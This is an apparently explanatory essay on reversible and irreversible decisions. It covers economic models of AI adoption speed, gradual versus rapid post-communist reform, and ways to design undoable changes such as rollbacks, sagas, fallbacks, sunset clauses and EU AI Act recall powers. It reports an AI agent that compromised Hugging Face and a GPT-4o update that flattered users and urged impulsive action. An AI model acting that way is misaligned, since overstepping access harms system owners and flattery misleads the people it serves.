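| 10 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
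| 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 69 per cent | 100 per cent | None |
| 28 per cent | 100 per cent | 42 per cent | None | None |
| 35 per cent | 100 per cent | None | None | None |
| 45 per cent | None | None | None | None |

If the city could learn nothing, it would treat every road when the chance of harm was below 25 per cent and none when it was above, whether or not it could go back. If it learns by use and can go back, it starts treating roads even when it expects to lose money in the first winter. At a 35 per cent chance of harm, it loses £0.4 million on average that winter, but what it learns is worth more. If it cannot go back, an optimistic city treats fewer roads than it would without learning and a moderately pessimistic one treats more, so both treat some of their roads.

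Learning in a laboratory never gives the city a reason to start earlier, and when the city learns that way, irreversibility gives it a reason to wait. Economists who favour delay and those who favour speed may therefore agree about how harmful AI could be but disagree about where people will discover the harm. Gans thinks laboratories work best where real use resembles the test, as with medicines or building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A test of AI in a few classrooms, for example, might detect a loss of motivation among students but miss the new ways of learning that develop later.

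A good laboratory is also worth more to a city that cannot reverse its decision. When the chance of harm is 20 per cent, the laboratory raises that city's expected gain from £0.43 million to £0.72 million. It adds nothing for a city that can reverse its decision, because that city can get the same information by treating every road for one winter.

The 69 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that treating half the roads gives only a 50 per cent chance of noticing corrosion. If treating a tenth of the roads were certain to reveal it, a city that could not undo the treatment should treat just that tenth, and its expected gain would rise to about £0.69 million, nearly as much as with the laboratory. This is the argument for staged release when a harm shows up on a small scale.

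Gans recommends that governments preserve the ability to change course in another way, by paying for research into AI designs that the market neglects. Companies tend to concentrate on a few designs, and by the time a harm appears, the leading design may be so far ahead that nobody can switch to a safer one. He compares this to nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor and later designers found it hard to switch.

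### Speed limits when the firm knows more

In practice, people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and its developer usually learns more than the regulator. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this situation with a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up its technology. The firm cares more about the gains, or less about the harms, than society does. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm has learned or what it wants, and looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

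They prove that the best rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in control, using only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further, though the firm may go as slowly as it likes. For example, the regulator might allow an AI system in 100 hospitals this year, then raise the limit to 1,000 next year if the reports are good or keep it at 100 if they are bad.

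A firm that goes up to the limit does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it must have learned something discouraging or seen an advantage in waiting. Since this firm gives less weight to harm than society does, society also gains when the firm holds back. The limit therefore never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had been in control.

When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only such rule that a regulator would never want to abandon later. If a regulator added payments that reward the firm for scaling up to the limit, for instance, those payments might push the firm to continue after receiving bad news, so the regulator would do better to cancel them.

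Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument for slowing down in order to learn depends on the assumption that the firm can never reduce the level of its technology. After bad reports, the regulator can stop more hospitals from adopting the system, but the 100 that have it must keep it. Gans's reversible case suggests that if hospitals could drop the system at little cost, learning by use might favour a faster start. A limit could still be useful then, because a firm that cares too little about harm might keep selling a system that society wanted withdrawn, but Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems do not cover that case.

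They also give a reason for speed limits that does not depend on learning. Going slowly gives people time to develop protections, such as new laws, safety research or vaccines. In this version of the model, a harmful technology can become safe over time, but this happens no faster at larger scales and may happen more slowly.

Suppose everyone knows that a new kind of vehicle is dangerous on streets without barriers, and that the barriers will take three years to build. The town should keep the vehicles off its streets until then, even though it has nothing to learn and could remove them overnight. Being able to remove them quickly would not protect people, who would be hurt every day the vehicles were in use.

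This reason weakens if people can learn to protect themselves only by using a technology, since a large early roll-out might then speed up the work on protections. It disappears if nobody uses the extra time. A town that delays the vehicles for three years without building any barriers will face the same danger when they arrive.

### Room to retrain

Sometimes firms could easily reverse a change but the people it affected could not. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a working paper from Torcuato Di Tella University, models workers who lose their jobs to automation. The share of jobs eventually automated is fixed, and only the speed varies. Workers who lose routine jobs queue for retraining, which has limited capacity. When the queue is long and wages in other jobs are falling, more of them give up looking for work. In the model, those who give up never return, even if firms later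 reverse their decision to automate.

The paper compares two economies in which automation eventually takes 35 per cent of jobs. In the slow one, adoption at first doubles about every four and a half years, and at the peak about 1.3 per cent of the workforce loses its jobs each year. In the fast one, adoption doubles about every eight months, and job losses peak at almost 9 per cent of the workforce a year. Eventually, 93.2 per cent of working-age people remain in the labour force in the slow economy and 85.3 per cent in the fast one. Wages for non-routine work are lower in the fast economy for about 33 years and then higher, because fewer people are left to do it. The faster transition was not good for workers in general, even though it raised these wages in the long run.

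Levy Yeyati concludes that the best speed of adoption is slower than firms would choose, because no firm counts the places its former workers take up in the retraining queue. The best speed rises with retraining capacity, so a government can allow faster adoption by investing in retraining, and the investment does more good if it comes before the peak. Firms can help by retraining their own workers, who then never join the public queue. In this model, retraining capacity determines how much speed a society can handle, much as the time needed to respond does for other errors.

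The paper's numbers are less convincing. In one example the best speed of adoption is 0.36 and the market speed is 0.90, with higher numbers meaning faster adoption. But 0.90 is only an illustration, and the paper's survey-based range for actual AI adoption is 0.3 to 0.6. If that range is right, real adoption might be close to the best speed. The result also requires leaving the workforce permanently to be costlier than unemployment, and the example makes it five times as costly per year. The paper proposes to set that cost so that the model reproduces the gap between the market speed and the best speed, but nobody can observe the best speed. To keep the analysis simple, Levy Yeyati also leaves out the extra demand for workers that higher output would create, and he acknowledges that this exaggerates the number who leave. His argument that retraining capacity and speed should rise together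 seems sound, but it does not establish that AI adoption is now too fast.

### What the models leave out

The correction lag plays little part in any of the models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone notices a disaster at once and sectors that can switch back do so immediately, so reversible adoption causes no loss when it goes wrong. The result changes if every sector can switch back but needs a year to notice the harm and act. At the model's 2.6 per cent growth rate, a sector facing the worst damage should then wait between six and seven years before adopting, instead of starting at once. That is much less than 43 years, but still a long delay for a change that people can fully undo. The wait would be longer still if the harm kept doubling during the lag.

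The models also treat reversibility as fixed, so a sector that adopted the new technology fifteen years ago is as likely to be able to switch back as one that adopted it yesterday. In reality, switching back gets harder as a technology becomes entrenched. A planner who expected this would be more careful about early adoption than the models suggest, or would check regularly that switching back was still possible.

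Acemoglu and Lensman assume that sectors get stuck independently of one another. With η at 0.5, about half the sectors using the new technology can always go back. But if all of them depended on the same computer network, a failure to replace it might leave them all stuck at once. The average loss would be the same, so the model's planner, who cares only about averages, would be indifferent, though most people would mind having no working sectors to fall back on. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that attitudes to risk could change the results greatly, and they cite work by the economist Chad Jones on AI and human extinction.

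One sector's choices can also make it harder for other sectors to reverse theirs. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) describes a spiral in which firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other firms lose sales and cut costs by replacing workers too. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for roughly half or more of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI may take over. New kinds of jobs would weaken the spiral. If it were strong, a firm that regretted replacing its staff could rehire them but could not restore its customers' incomes, so the chance of getting stuck would rise as more firms switched.

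Chen calls the work a stress test, not a forecast, and its mathematics needs checking. The paper gives a threshold for the growth of AI capability above which the spiral becomes explosive, but the stability expression in the accompanying proof implies the opposite, that the economy becomes more stable as displacement speeds up. Chen's argument that the harm could be noticed late does not depend on that proof. Employers may begin by leaving posts unfilled, which is harder to observe than dismissals, so the spiral could be well under way before it appears in the usual statistics.

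All these models assume that a single planner or regulator can enforce a decision, whereas AI companies work in several countries whose governments compete. The models also cover only one technology, so they don't help determine the order in which to make several connected reforms, a question that divided economists when communism ended in Europe.

Nobody in these models can pay to make a change easier to undo either, but the city could, for example by renting a depot for its old salt lorries. If a laboratory is about to test the chemical, being able to go back raises the city's best expected gain from £0.72 million to £0.92 million, so the depot is worth up to £0.2 million. If the city can learn only by treating its roads, it raises the gain from £0.43 million to £0.92 million, so the depot is worth almost £0.5 million. People should therefore be willing to pay most for reversibility when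 they cannot find out about a harm in advance.

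## Rapid and gradual reform after communism

In a planned economy the state owned most firms, set most prices and told factories what to make. China began to change this system in 1978, and after 1989 governments across central Europe and the former Soviet Union had to replace it with markets. Advocates of a "big bang", or shock therapy, wanted to free prices, balance the budget and privatise state firms at about the same time. Gradualists wanted to introduce these reforms one after another and learn from each.

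The two camps also disagreed about how much anyone knew about the effects of reform. Roland (2001) writes in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics* that the big-bang camp treated the gains as certain, because it thought Western market economies plainly worked better and reformers only had to copy them. Some of its members wanted to break up the old state at once, much like the reformers Popper criticised for wanting to start with a clean canvas, and considered expertise on the communist economy a handicap. The gradualists, whom Roland links to Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek, thought a reform could succeed, as West Germany's had, or fail badly. Nobody had a theory of the transition when it began, and economists failed to predict the large fall in output after governments freed prices. Roland favours the gradualists and helped to build their best-known model.

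### What an early way back is worth

Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland first argued for gradualism on budgetary grounds. Their 1991 paper, *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition to a Market Economy*, models a government that must compensate workers who leave inefficient firms but does not know what other jobs each of them could get. If compensating everybody at once costs too much, the government does better to reform in stages.

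Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, model a government that chooses the speed and order of large reforms without knowing how they will turn out. The reforms work properly only together, so a half-finished package is costly. A government that knew the result in advance would therefore carry out a good package all at once and reject a bad one. Without that knowledge, it can learn from the first stage whether the rest is worth doing, and turn back before it has changed everything.

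Suppose a full reform is equally likely to be worth 10 or to prove bad, in which case the government reverses it. Reversing an all-at-once reform costs 8, so its expected value is

½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1

A government that works in two stages bears a transitional loss of 1, but it finds out after the first stage whether the reform is bad, and turning back then costs only 2. The expected value is

−1 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = 3

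The gradual path is better here. But if the government could also reverse the big bang at a cost of 2, the big bang would be worth 4 and would be the better choice. The two paths are equally good when reversing the big bang costs 4.

In general, gradual reform is better when

(1 − p)(C − c) > T

where p is the chance that the reform is good, C is the cost of reversing all of it, c is the cost of reversing the first stage, and T is the transitional loss. The prize of 10 drops out because both paths collect it, though if the gradual path collects it later, the loss from waiting belongs in T. In the example the gradual path wins unless the chance of failure is below one in six.

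The first stage also has to be informative. Suppose it exposes a bad reform only with probability s, and otherwise the government carries on and loses 8 reversing the whole package. The gradual path is then worth 3s, which is more than the big bang's 1 only if s is above a third. Grigoriadis's lecture slides on the model, *Transition*, give corresponding conditions for preferring the big bang: the hardship between stages is too great, people learn nothing from a partial reform, or the whole package is very promising.

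Roland explains that a government should begin with reforms likely to please most voters. If the first stage cannot last by itself, voters who like it must accept the next one to keep their gains. A government that begins with closures and job losses gives voters a reason to reverse the reforms.

Going slowly can be worthwhile even if a reform could be reversed without loss. Gavin (1993), in *Unemployment and the Economics of Gradualist Policy Reform*, models an economy in which old industries can shrink faster than new ones can grow. A sudden reform puts too many people out of work at once, and removing the old distortions gradually makes the adjustment more efficient. Workers in Gavin's model wait for jobs, as those in Levy Yeyati's model of automation wait for retraining.

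### Poland, Russia and the way back

Poland is the usual example of shock therapy. In January 1990 its finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, freed prices, and the government devalued the currency to the black-market rate and put a prohibitive tax on wage increases. According to Grigoriadis, subsidies fell from 16 to 7 per cent of national income that year, and the budget went from a deficit of 8 per cent to a small surplus. Output fell sharply and then recovered, but inflation was still about 70 per cent in 1991.

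Yet much of the Polish programme was gradual. Parliament passed a privatisation law in July 1990, but the government delayed mass privatisation for years and then carried it out on a smaller scale. Tax and banking reform came in 1993. Poland thus moved fastest on prices, which a government can control again by decree, and slowly on ownership, which is much harder to take back. Bulgaria, for example, largely reversed its price liberalisation between 1994 and 1997.

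Russia freed prices in January 1992 and privatised most of its large firms between 1993 and the end of 1994, but failed to stabilise its currency until 1995. The reformers wanted a class of private owners who would stop any later government from restoring communism. Roland thinks they succeeded too well, because the businessmen who gained most, the "oligarchs", became powerful enough to block tax reform, stronger law enforcement and secure property rights for others. The reformers had made reform harder to reverse before they knew whether it was good.

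The speed of privatisation does not fully explain the difference. Estonia also sold its firms quickly, mainly by auction to outsiders, and was among the first ex-communist countries to qualify for talks on joining the European Union. The Czech Republic gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares and did far better than Russia, although Roland reports that managers and owners stripped firms of their assets in both countries. Who received the firms, and whether courts and police could restrain the new owners, probably mattered at least as much as how quickly the firms changed hands.

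Central Europe also benefited from the prospect of joining the EU. People there put up with more hardship because they saw the reforms as a way into the West, and a government that reversed them risked keeping its country out. This discouraged reversal but left room for correction. When former communists returned to office, they questioned the speed of the reforms and who bore the hardship, but not the direction. In Poland, a left-wing coalition slowed privatisation from 1993 to 1997 while the economy grew well.

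### China's two prices

China freed prices without abolishing the plan. Under the dual-track system, a firm still delivered a fixed quota at the planned price and could sell anything beyond the quota at the market price.

Suppose a steel mill must deliver 100 tonnes to a tractor factory at 500 yuan a tonne, and the market price is 900. If the government frees all prices overnight, the tractor factory has to find another 40,000 yuan and may close. Under the dual-track system, it still gets its 100 tonnes at the old price, and the mill makes 20 more tonnes to sell to new customers at 900 yuan a tonne. The mill and its new customers gain, and the tractor factory is no worse off. If the quotas stay the same while output grows by 10 per cent a year, the planned share falls to about half within seven years without anyone losing a planned delivery.

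China's dual-track price system changed prices across the whole country, but it limited the harm because the old planned deliveries continued as a fallback if the market failed. However, officials who could buy at the planned price and resell at the market price made fortunes, so they gained from keeping the reform half-finished. Their corruption was among the grievances behind the protests of 1989.

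Chinese leaders also tested reforms locally. In the late 1970s some villages let households farm their own plots and keep what they grew above a quota. Harvests rose, villages in other provinces followed, and by the mid-1980s nearly all rural households farmed this way. Four coastal "special economic zones" opened to foreign investors at about the same time as the village trials. The farming reform was gradual because people tested it first, but it then reached hundreds of millions of people in a few years. Its success helped build support for the harder job of reforming state firms.

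China's economy grew strongly for two decades while Russia's shrank through most of the 1990s, but their starting points were very different. About seven in ten Chinese workers were farmers in 1978, so new firms could hire farmers without state factories having to close first. Most Russians already worked in state industry and services, so new firms had to draw workers from old ones. The Soviet state also collapsed just as reform began, while the Chinese Communist Party stayed in control.

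Critics often dismiss the Chinese evidence because a dictatorship can carry out reforms that voters would reject. Roland replies that China's leaders designed their reforms to benefit a majority and did not force painful ones on the population. He also thinks the lack of democracy made property rights harder to protect, but he leaves open whether a democratic China could have kept up the same process. China is therefore good evidence that gradual reform can work, but weak evidence that Russia could have taken the same path.

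### Comparing 25 countries

Studies of many countries can allow for some of these differences. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared former communist countries more than 25 years after the fall of the Berlin Wall. It found that early and rapid reformers had far outperformed gradual ones in income per head and on the United Nations' Human Development Index, and had gone through shorter recessions. This counts against the common claim that slow reform spares people pain.

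But countries did not choose their speed at random. Several of the fast reformers bordered the EU and hoped to join it, which may have helped them both to reform and to grow. Growth can also make reform easier, so some countries may have reformed quickly because they were doing well.

In *On the speed of economic reform*, Merlevede and Schoors (2005) estimated growth, reform and foreign investment together, because each may affect the others, and allowed for starting conditions. They used 253 yearly observations from 25 countries and an index of reform that runs from 1 for a planned economy to 4.3 for a market economy. New reforms reduced growth in the same year, while reforms already in place raised it. Growth also encouraged reform.

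Most earlier studies implied that undoing a reform briefly raised growth, simply because carrying one out reduced it. Merlevede and Schoors estimated the effect of reversals separately and found that they reduced growth, especially in countries that had already reformed extensively. By their estimates, a country that falls from 3.3 to 2 on the reform index loses about 17 percentage points of growth that year, while one that falls from 2.3 to 2 loses less than 2 points. Part of this difference comes from the form of their equation, which multiplies the size of a reversal by the level of reform already reached.

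They then simulated both strategies for an average country. The big bang completes the reform in four years and the gradual path in nine. Without a reversal, output under the big bang is lower at first but overtakes output under the gradual path after about four years. If the government reverses course in the third year, output under the big bang stays lower until the simulation ends.

Gradual reform is the better choice for a policymaker who cares only about final output if the chance of an early reversal is above roughly 40 to 50 per cent, depending on the year of the reversal. For a policymaker who counts output over the whole period, the threshold is 22 to 31 per cent. In the data, 12 of the 25 countries had a reversal, so Merlevede and Schoors conclude that gradual reform suits the average country.

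The comparison is loose, because the count of 12 countries includes any reversal, early or late, while the thresholds apply to a large retreat in one particular early year. Both strategies also have the same chance of reversal in the simulations. Advocates of the big bang think speed makes a reversal less likely, because it gives opponents less time to organise and creates owners who will defend the new system. If they are right, the thresholds are too low. Merlevede and Schoors make a good case that reversal causes large economic losses for fast reformers, but they do not test whether speed makes reversal less likely.

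They also found that a government facing an election within the first three years would always prefer gradual reform, even with no risk of reversal, because the gains from a big bang come too late. Governments may therefore choose slow reform out of impatience as well as caution.

### Reforms meant to be permanent

According to Roland, in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, both big-bang reformers and gradualists aimed to make reform irreversible. Big-bang reformers hoped to constrain later governments by acting fast, while gradualists wanted to order reforms so that support grew until few people wished to go back.

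Firms hesitate to build factories under a reform that may not last, because waiting lets them see whether it survives before they commit money. A successful first stage reassures them. In an earlier draft of their 1995 article, Dewatripont and Roland argued that the resulting investment could make a gradual reform harder to reverse than a sudden one. The investment would entrench the reform, but only after people had seen some results.

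The best argument for locking a reform in is that people may otherwise never start it. Grigoriadis sets out the general case. Suppose 40 per cent of people will gain 10 each from a reform and 60 per cent will lose 5 each, but nobody knows beforehand who will gain. The average gain is 1, so people would vote for the reform. Once it is in place, the 60 per cent who have lost vote to repeal it. If voters foresee this and repeal is costly, they never start the reform. A ban on repeal would solve the problem, but so would a promise of compensation. If each winner paid 8, each loser would receive about 5.3, and everybody would gain. Compensation gives the losers a reason to keep the reform, though they have to trust the winners to keep paying.

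Opponents may also undo a reform that most people would have liked. Suppose that in the two-stage example, hostile politicians take over after a successful first stage with probability q and reverse it at a cost of 2. The gradual path is then worth 3 − 6q. If a big bang is safe from reversal because undoing it would cost 8, it is better than the gradual path once q is above a third.

But the same obstacle protects bad reforms. Suppose a bad reform left in place for good would be worth −20, and the people who profit from it can block its reversal with probability b. The all-at-once reform is then worth 1 − 6b, so it is not worth attempting if b is above one sixth. Reformers therefore have to compare the chance that hostile politicians will destroy a good reform with the chance that its beneficiaries will preserve a bad one. Russia's privatisers worried mainly about the communists and too little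 about the new owners.

Some on the left share free-market economists' wish to make reforms permanent. Jones, writing for the British left, complains that a left-wing government may lose office within a few years and its successor may undo its reforms. He points out that a new government can quickly cut a tax or abolish public health insurance, but people keep the education they have received and a railway stays until somebody demolishes it. He also thinks people defend a reform more strongly if they helped shape it through public debate.

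Such support discourages repeal, but citizens who change their minds can still vote the policy out. Mass privatisation in Russia was meant to rely on a small group of owners, whose influence did not depend on whether most people were content. The two methods may protect a good reform equally well, but the owners could also protect a bad one after most people had turned against it. Protecting a particular division of the state's factories does not help people correct errors in the way that protecting courts and elections does.

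Gradual reform can also let a government win approval for each stage of a plan without voters ever judging the whole. Dewatripont and Roland showed in 1991 that a government which controls the agenda can win majority approval for plans that harm the majority over time. It threatens to form a different majority for its next proposal, so each group accepts a poor offer now for fear of a worse one later.

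Good reforms are reversed far more often in some settings than in others. Most of the policies that passed in Freitas-Groff's study of American referendums lasted, but nearly half of the transition countries reversed some of their reforms within about a decade. Reformers in a settled democracy therefore have less reason to make their laws hard to repeal than reformers had in Moscow in 1992. If they do so anyway, opponents who later take office can use the same methods.

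## Designing changes so that they can be undone

Reformers can prepare a way to undo a change before they make it. Software engineers do this routinely and lawmakers occasionally. Their techniques differ in what they restore, how quickly they work and how much they cost.

### Returning to an earlier version

When a company releases a new version of a program, it usually keeps the old one. If the new version fails, engineers can send users' requests back to the old one, which is called a rollback. This restores the program's earlier behaviour, often within minutes, and requires little beyond storage and the work of keeping two versions usable.

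The technique suits hosted AI models, which run on their provider's computers and which people use over the internet, because the provider can replace the model for everyone without users having to install anything. OpenAI replaced a model this way on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models that ran ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

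By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

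OpenAI corrected its GPT-4o update in about five days, taking roughly three to notice the problem and less than two to repair it. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that the service had 500 million active users. The change was fast and very large, but OpenAI could still reverse it easily.

OpenAI could have saved most of those days by noticing the flattery before the release. It had given the update to a small group and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group liked the new model, as people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such doubts even when the figures look good. OpenAI also thought the flattery might have come from a combination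 of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. This would be the reverse of the case Elster worried about, in which reformers miss measures that succeed only in combination.

The rollback restored the earlier version of the model but could not change the conversations people had already had. If someone had quit a job because the model praised the idea, the rollback would not have reversed the resignation.

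Rollbacks also fail when the new version has stored data in a form the old version cannot read. Suppose a hospital's new booking program stores each patient's name in one field, while the old program used two. Going back after a week would mean losing that week's appointments or splitting thousands of names by hand. Engineers can avoid this by having the new program write every record in both formats, but rolling back stays easy only as long as the program keeps doing so.

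### Undoing what AI agents have done

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for people, such as editing files, sending messages or paying bills. Rolling back the model behind an agent changes only the agent's future actions, so its designers also need a way to undo each action it has already taken.

If an agent deletes a file, the computer can restore a saved copy in seconds. If it pays the wrong supplier, the firm can ask for the money back, which may take days and cost a fee. If it emails a patient's medical details to a stranger, the disclosure can't be undone.

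For actions like the payment, programmers use compensation, a second action that offsets the first. The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic version in 1987, which they called "sagas". The programmer divides a long task into steps and writes a compensating step for each. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds no hire car, the computer cancels the bookings in reverse order. This only roughly restores the earlier state, because the airline may keep a fee, and another traveller who found the flight full may have gone by train.

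Designers can reduce the damage by choosing the order of the steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, one of them irreversible, and each of the other nine has a 2 per cent chance of failing. The chance that at least one of the nine fails is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17 per cent

If the agent takes the irreversible step first, about one task in six will fail at a later step. If it takes the irreversible step last, it does so only when everything else has worked.

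In *GoEX* (2024), Shishir Patil and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to approve it beforehand. They therefore proposed giving agents an undo feature and limiting what an agent can damage while people check its work. This approach depends on somebody checking. An agent that takes 50 actions an hour takes 1,200 in a day, and a supervisor who looks once each morning may find that the hundredth was a mistake and that many of the next 1,100 depend on it.

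Compensation also needs other people's cooperation when an agent acts on their systems. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that American lawmakers are now proposing that developers build in a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model. A kill switch can stop an agent from doing more harm, but the owners of the systems it broke into still have to repair them.

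### Keeping the old way in working order

When people cannot reverse a change, they may still be able to do the work the old way. A hospital whose computers fail can go back to paper charts within the hour if the forms are on the ward and the nurses know how to use them. Staff can then do most of their work, usually more slowly, until the computers work again or the hospital replaces them.

Suppose a fallback costs 2 per cent of an organisation's budget each year, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the organisation will need it. If needing it and not having it would cost half the annual budget, the fallback prevents an expected loss of

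0.10 × 50 per cent = 5 per cent

of the budget a year. After paying for it, the organisation is 3 per cent better off on average. With the same costs, the fallback is worth keeping as long as the yearly chance of needing it is above 4 per cent, or once in 25 years.

This assumes that the fallback always works. If it works with probability w, the expected saving is only 5w per cent, and a fallback that works less than 40 per cent of the time loses money. Suppose an unpractised fallback works half the time, and spending another half per cent of the budget on drills raises this to 90 per cent.

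| Fallback | Yearly cost | Chance that it works | Expected loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept and practised | 2.5% | 90% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Kept but not practised | 2% | 50% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| A written plan only | 0.5% | 5% | 0.25% | −0.25% |

The drills add only a quarter to the cost but make the fallback four times as valuable. They are also an obvious target for savings, because a manager who cancels them sees no difference until the organisation needs its fallback. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that ordinary practice may not preserve every skill, so the drills should measure how well people perform.

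A fallback can also fail because it depends on the system it is meant to replace. If the hospital stores its blank paper forms as files on its network, a network failure disables both the main system and the paper backup. A second AI supplier is a weak fallback if both suppliers rent the same data centre. The fallback may also have become too small. A bank that kept 20 of its 200 telephone staff can answer a tenth of the calls it used to, and many more customers than usual will call when the app stops working.

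### Laws that expire

Freitas-Groff found that laws often last because nobody looks at them again. An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces a review, because the law ends on a fixed day unless the legislature renews it. If it expires, the earlier legal position returns without anyone having to win a vote for repeal. The main drawbacks are that reviews take up the legislature's time and that some firms hesitate to invest under a law that may not last.

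Some countries have used expiry dates to try out divisive changes. In 1965 the British parliament suspended the death penalty for murder for five years, and in December 1969 it made abolition permanent. France legalised abortion in 1975, also for five years, and made the law permanent at the end of 1979. Legislators who doubted either reform could vote for a trial, knowing that it would end unless parliament voted again.

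In Stockholm, drivers paid a charge to enter or leave the inner city from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic came back after the charges stopped. In September a narrow majority of the city's voters supported the charges, which became permanent in August 2007. Ending the charges as planned gave officials better evidence than a permanent change would have. Something else might have caused the fall in traffic, but this is much less likely because the traffic also returned when the charges stopped.

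When a law has an expiry date, inaction favors its opponents instead of its supporters. In 1994 the United States Congress banned the sale of many new semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Opponents did not need a majority to end the ban in 2004, because it lapsed when Congress did not renew it. A law that benefits many people a little may lapse in this way even if most people would have kept it.

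Legislatures can also renew laws with little scrutiny, or with no freedom to refuse, as Germany's did when it renewed the Enabling Act. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed a law giving investigators new surveillance powers, with 16 provisions set to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress may have considered this carefully, but an agency that has used a power for four years can point to cases that depended on it, while people who were wrongly watched may never find out.

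The review date should fall after the harm is likely to show and before going back becomes too expensive. In the earlier example, going back was worthwhile for about 16 years when the cost of undoing rose by 15 per cent a year, and for less than nine when it rose by 30 per cent. If the harm takes eight years to appear, a review would help at any time in the following eight years at the lower rate, but only in the following few months at the higher one.

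### Powers to withdraw a product

Governments can often order a company to take a dangerous product off the market. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers of this kind over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Under these powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

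When asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German report on the briefing, Cornelißen (2026) calls recall the strongest measure in the Act and thinks the Commission had not publicly raised it in connection with particular incidents before.

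*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, but the clause on recall has no such condition of its own. The AI Office, the Commission's department for these models, may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

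The provider therefore carries out the recall, though it risks a fine if it ignores the request. It is also uncertain what recalling a model would involve. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Systems are products built on models, and it is unclear how far the definition applies to a model itself.

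The Commission's process is likely to be slower than a company's own rollback. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights in EU product law, which normally include at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The AI Office can then evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. If all this took six months, a harm that doubled every four months would almost triple.

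Companies have also promised to build the means of withdrawal themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the call includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth. A shutdown mechanism complements a legal power because it makes withdrawal quick, while the power applies when the company does not want to use the mechanism.

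At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and reopened it on 28 April, after making changes that included an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

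The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. In their first study, published in 2023, they compared the output of more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools for getting around internet blocks. In a later version with more than 36,000 users, they found instead that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

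The two versions cast doubt on the figure of one half, but the disruption was short in both. ChatGPT was only four months old, so programmers could still return to their earlier habits and search engines, and some got around the ban. A ban now would probably disrupt their work more, since they have had three more years to build it around such tools.

### Published weights

The Commission and the Italian authority could both direct their orders at one company because that company ran the model. A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and adapt it. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a better version and ask people to delete the old one, but cannot make them do so.

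In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back the update that made GPT-4o flatter users if the model had been open.

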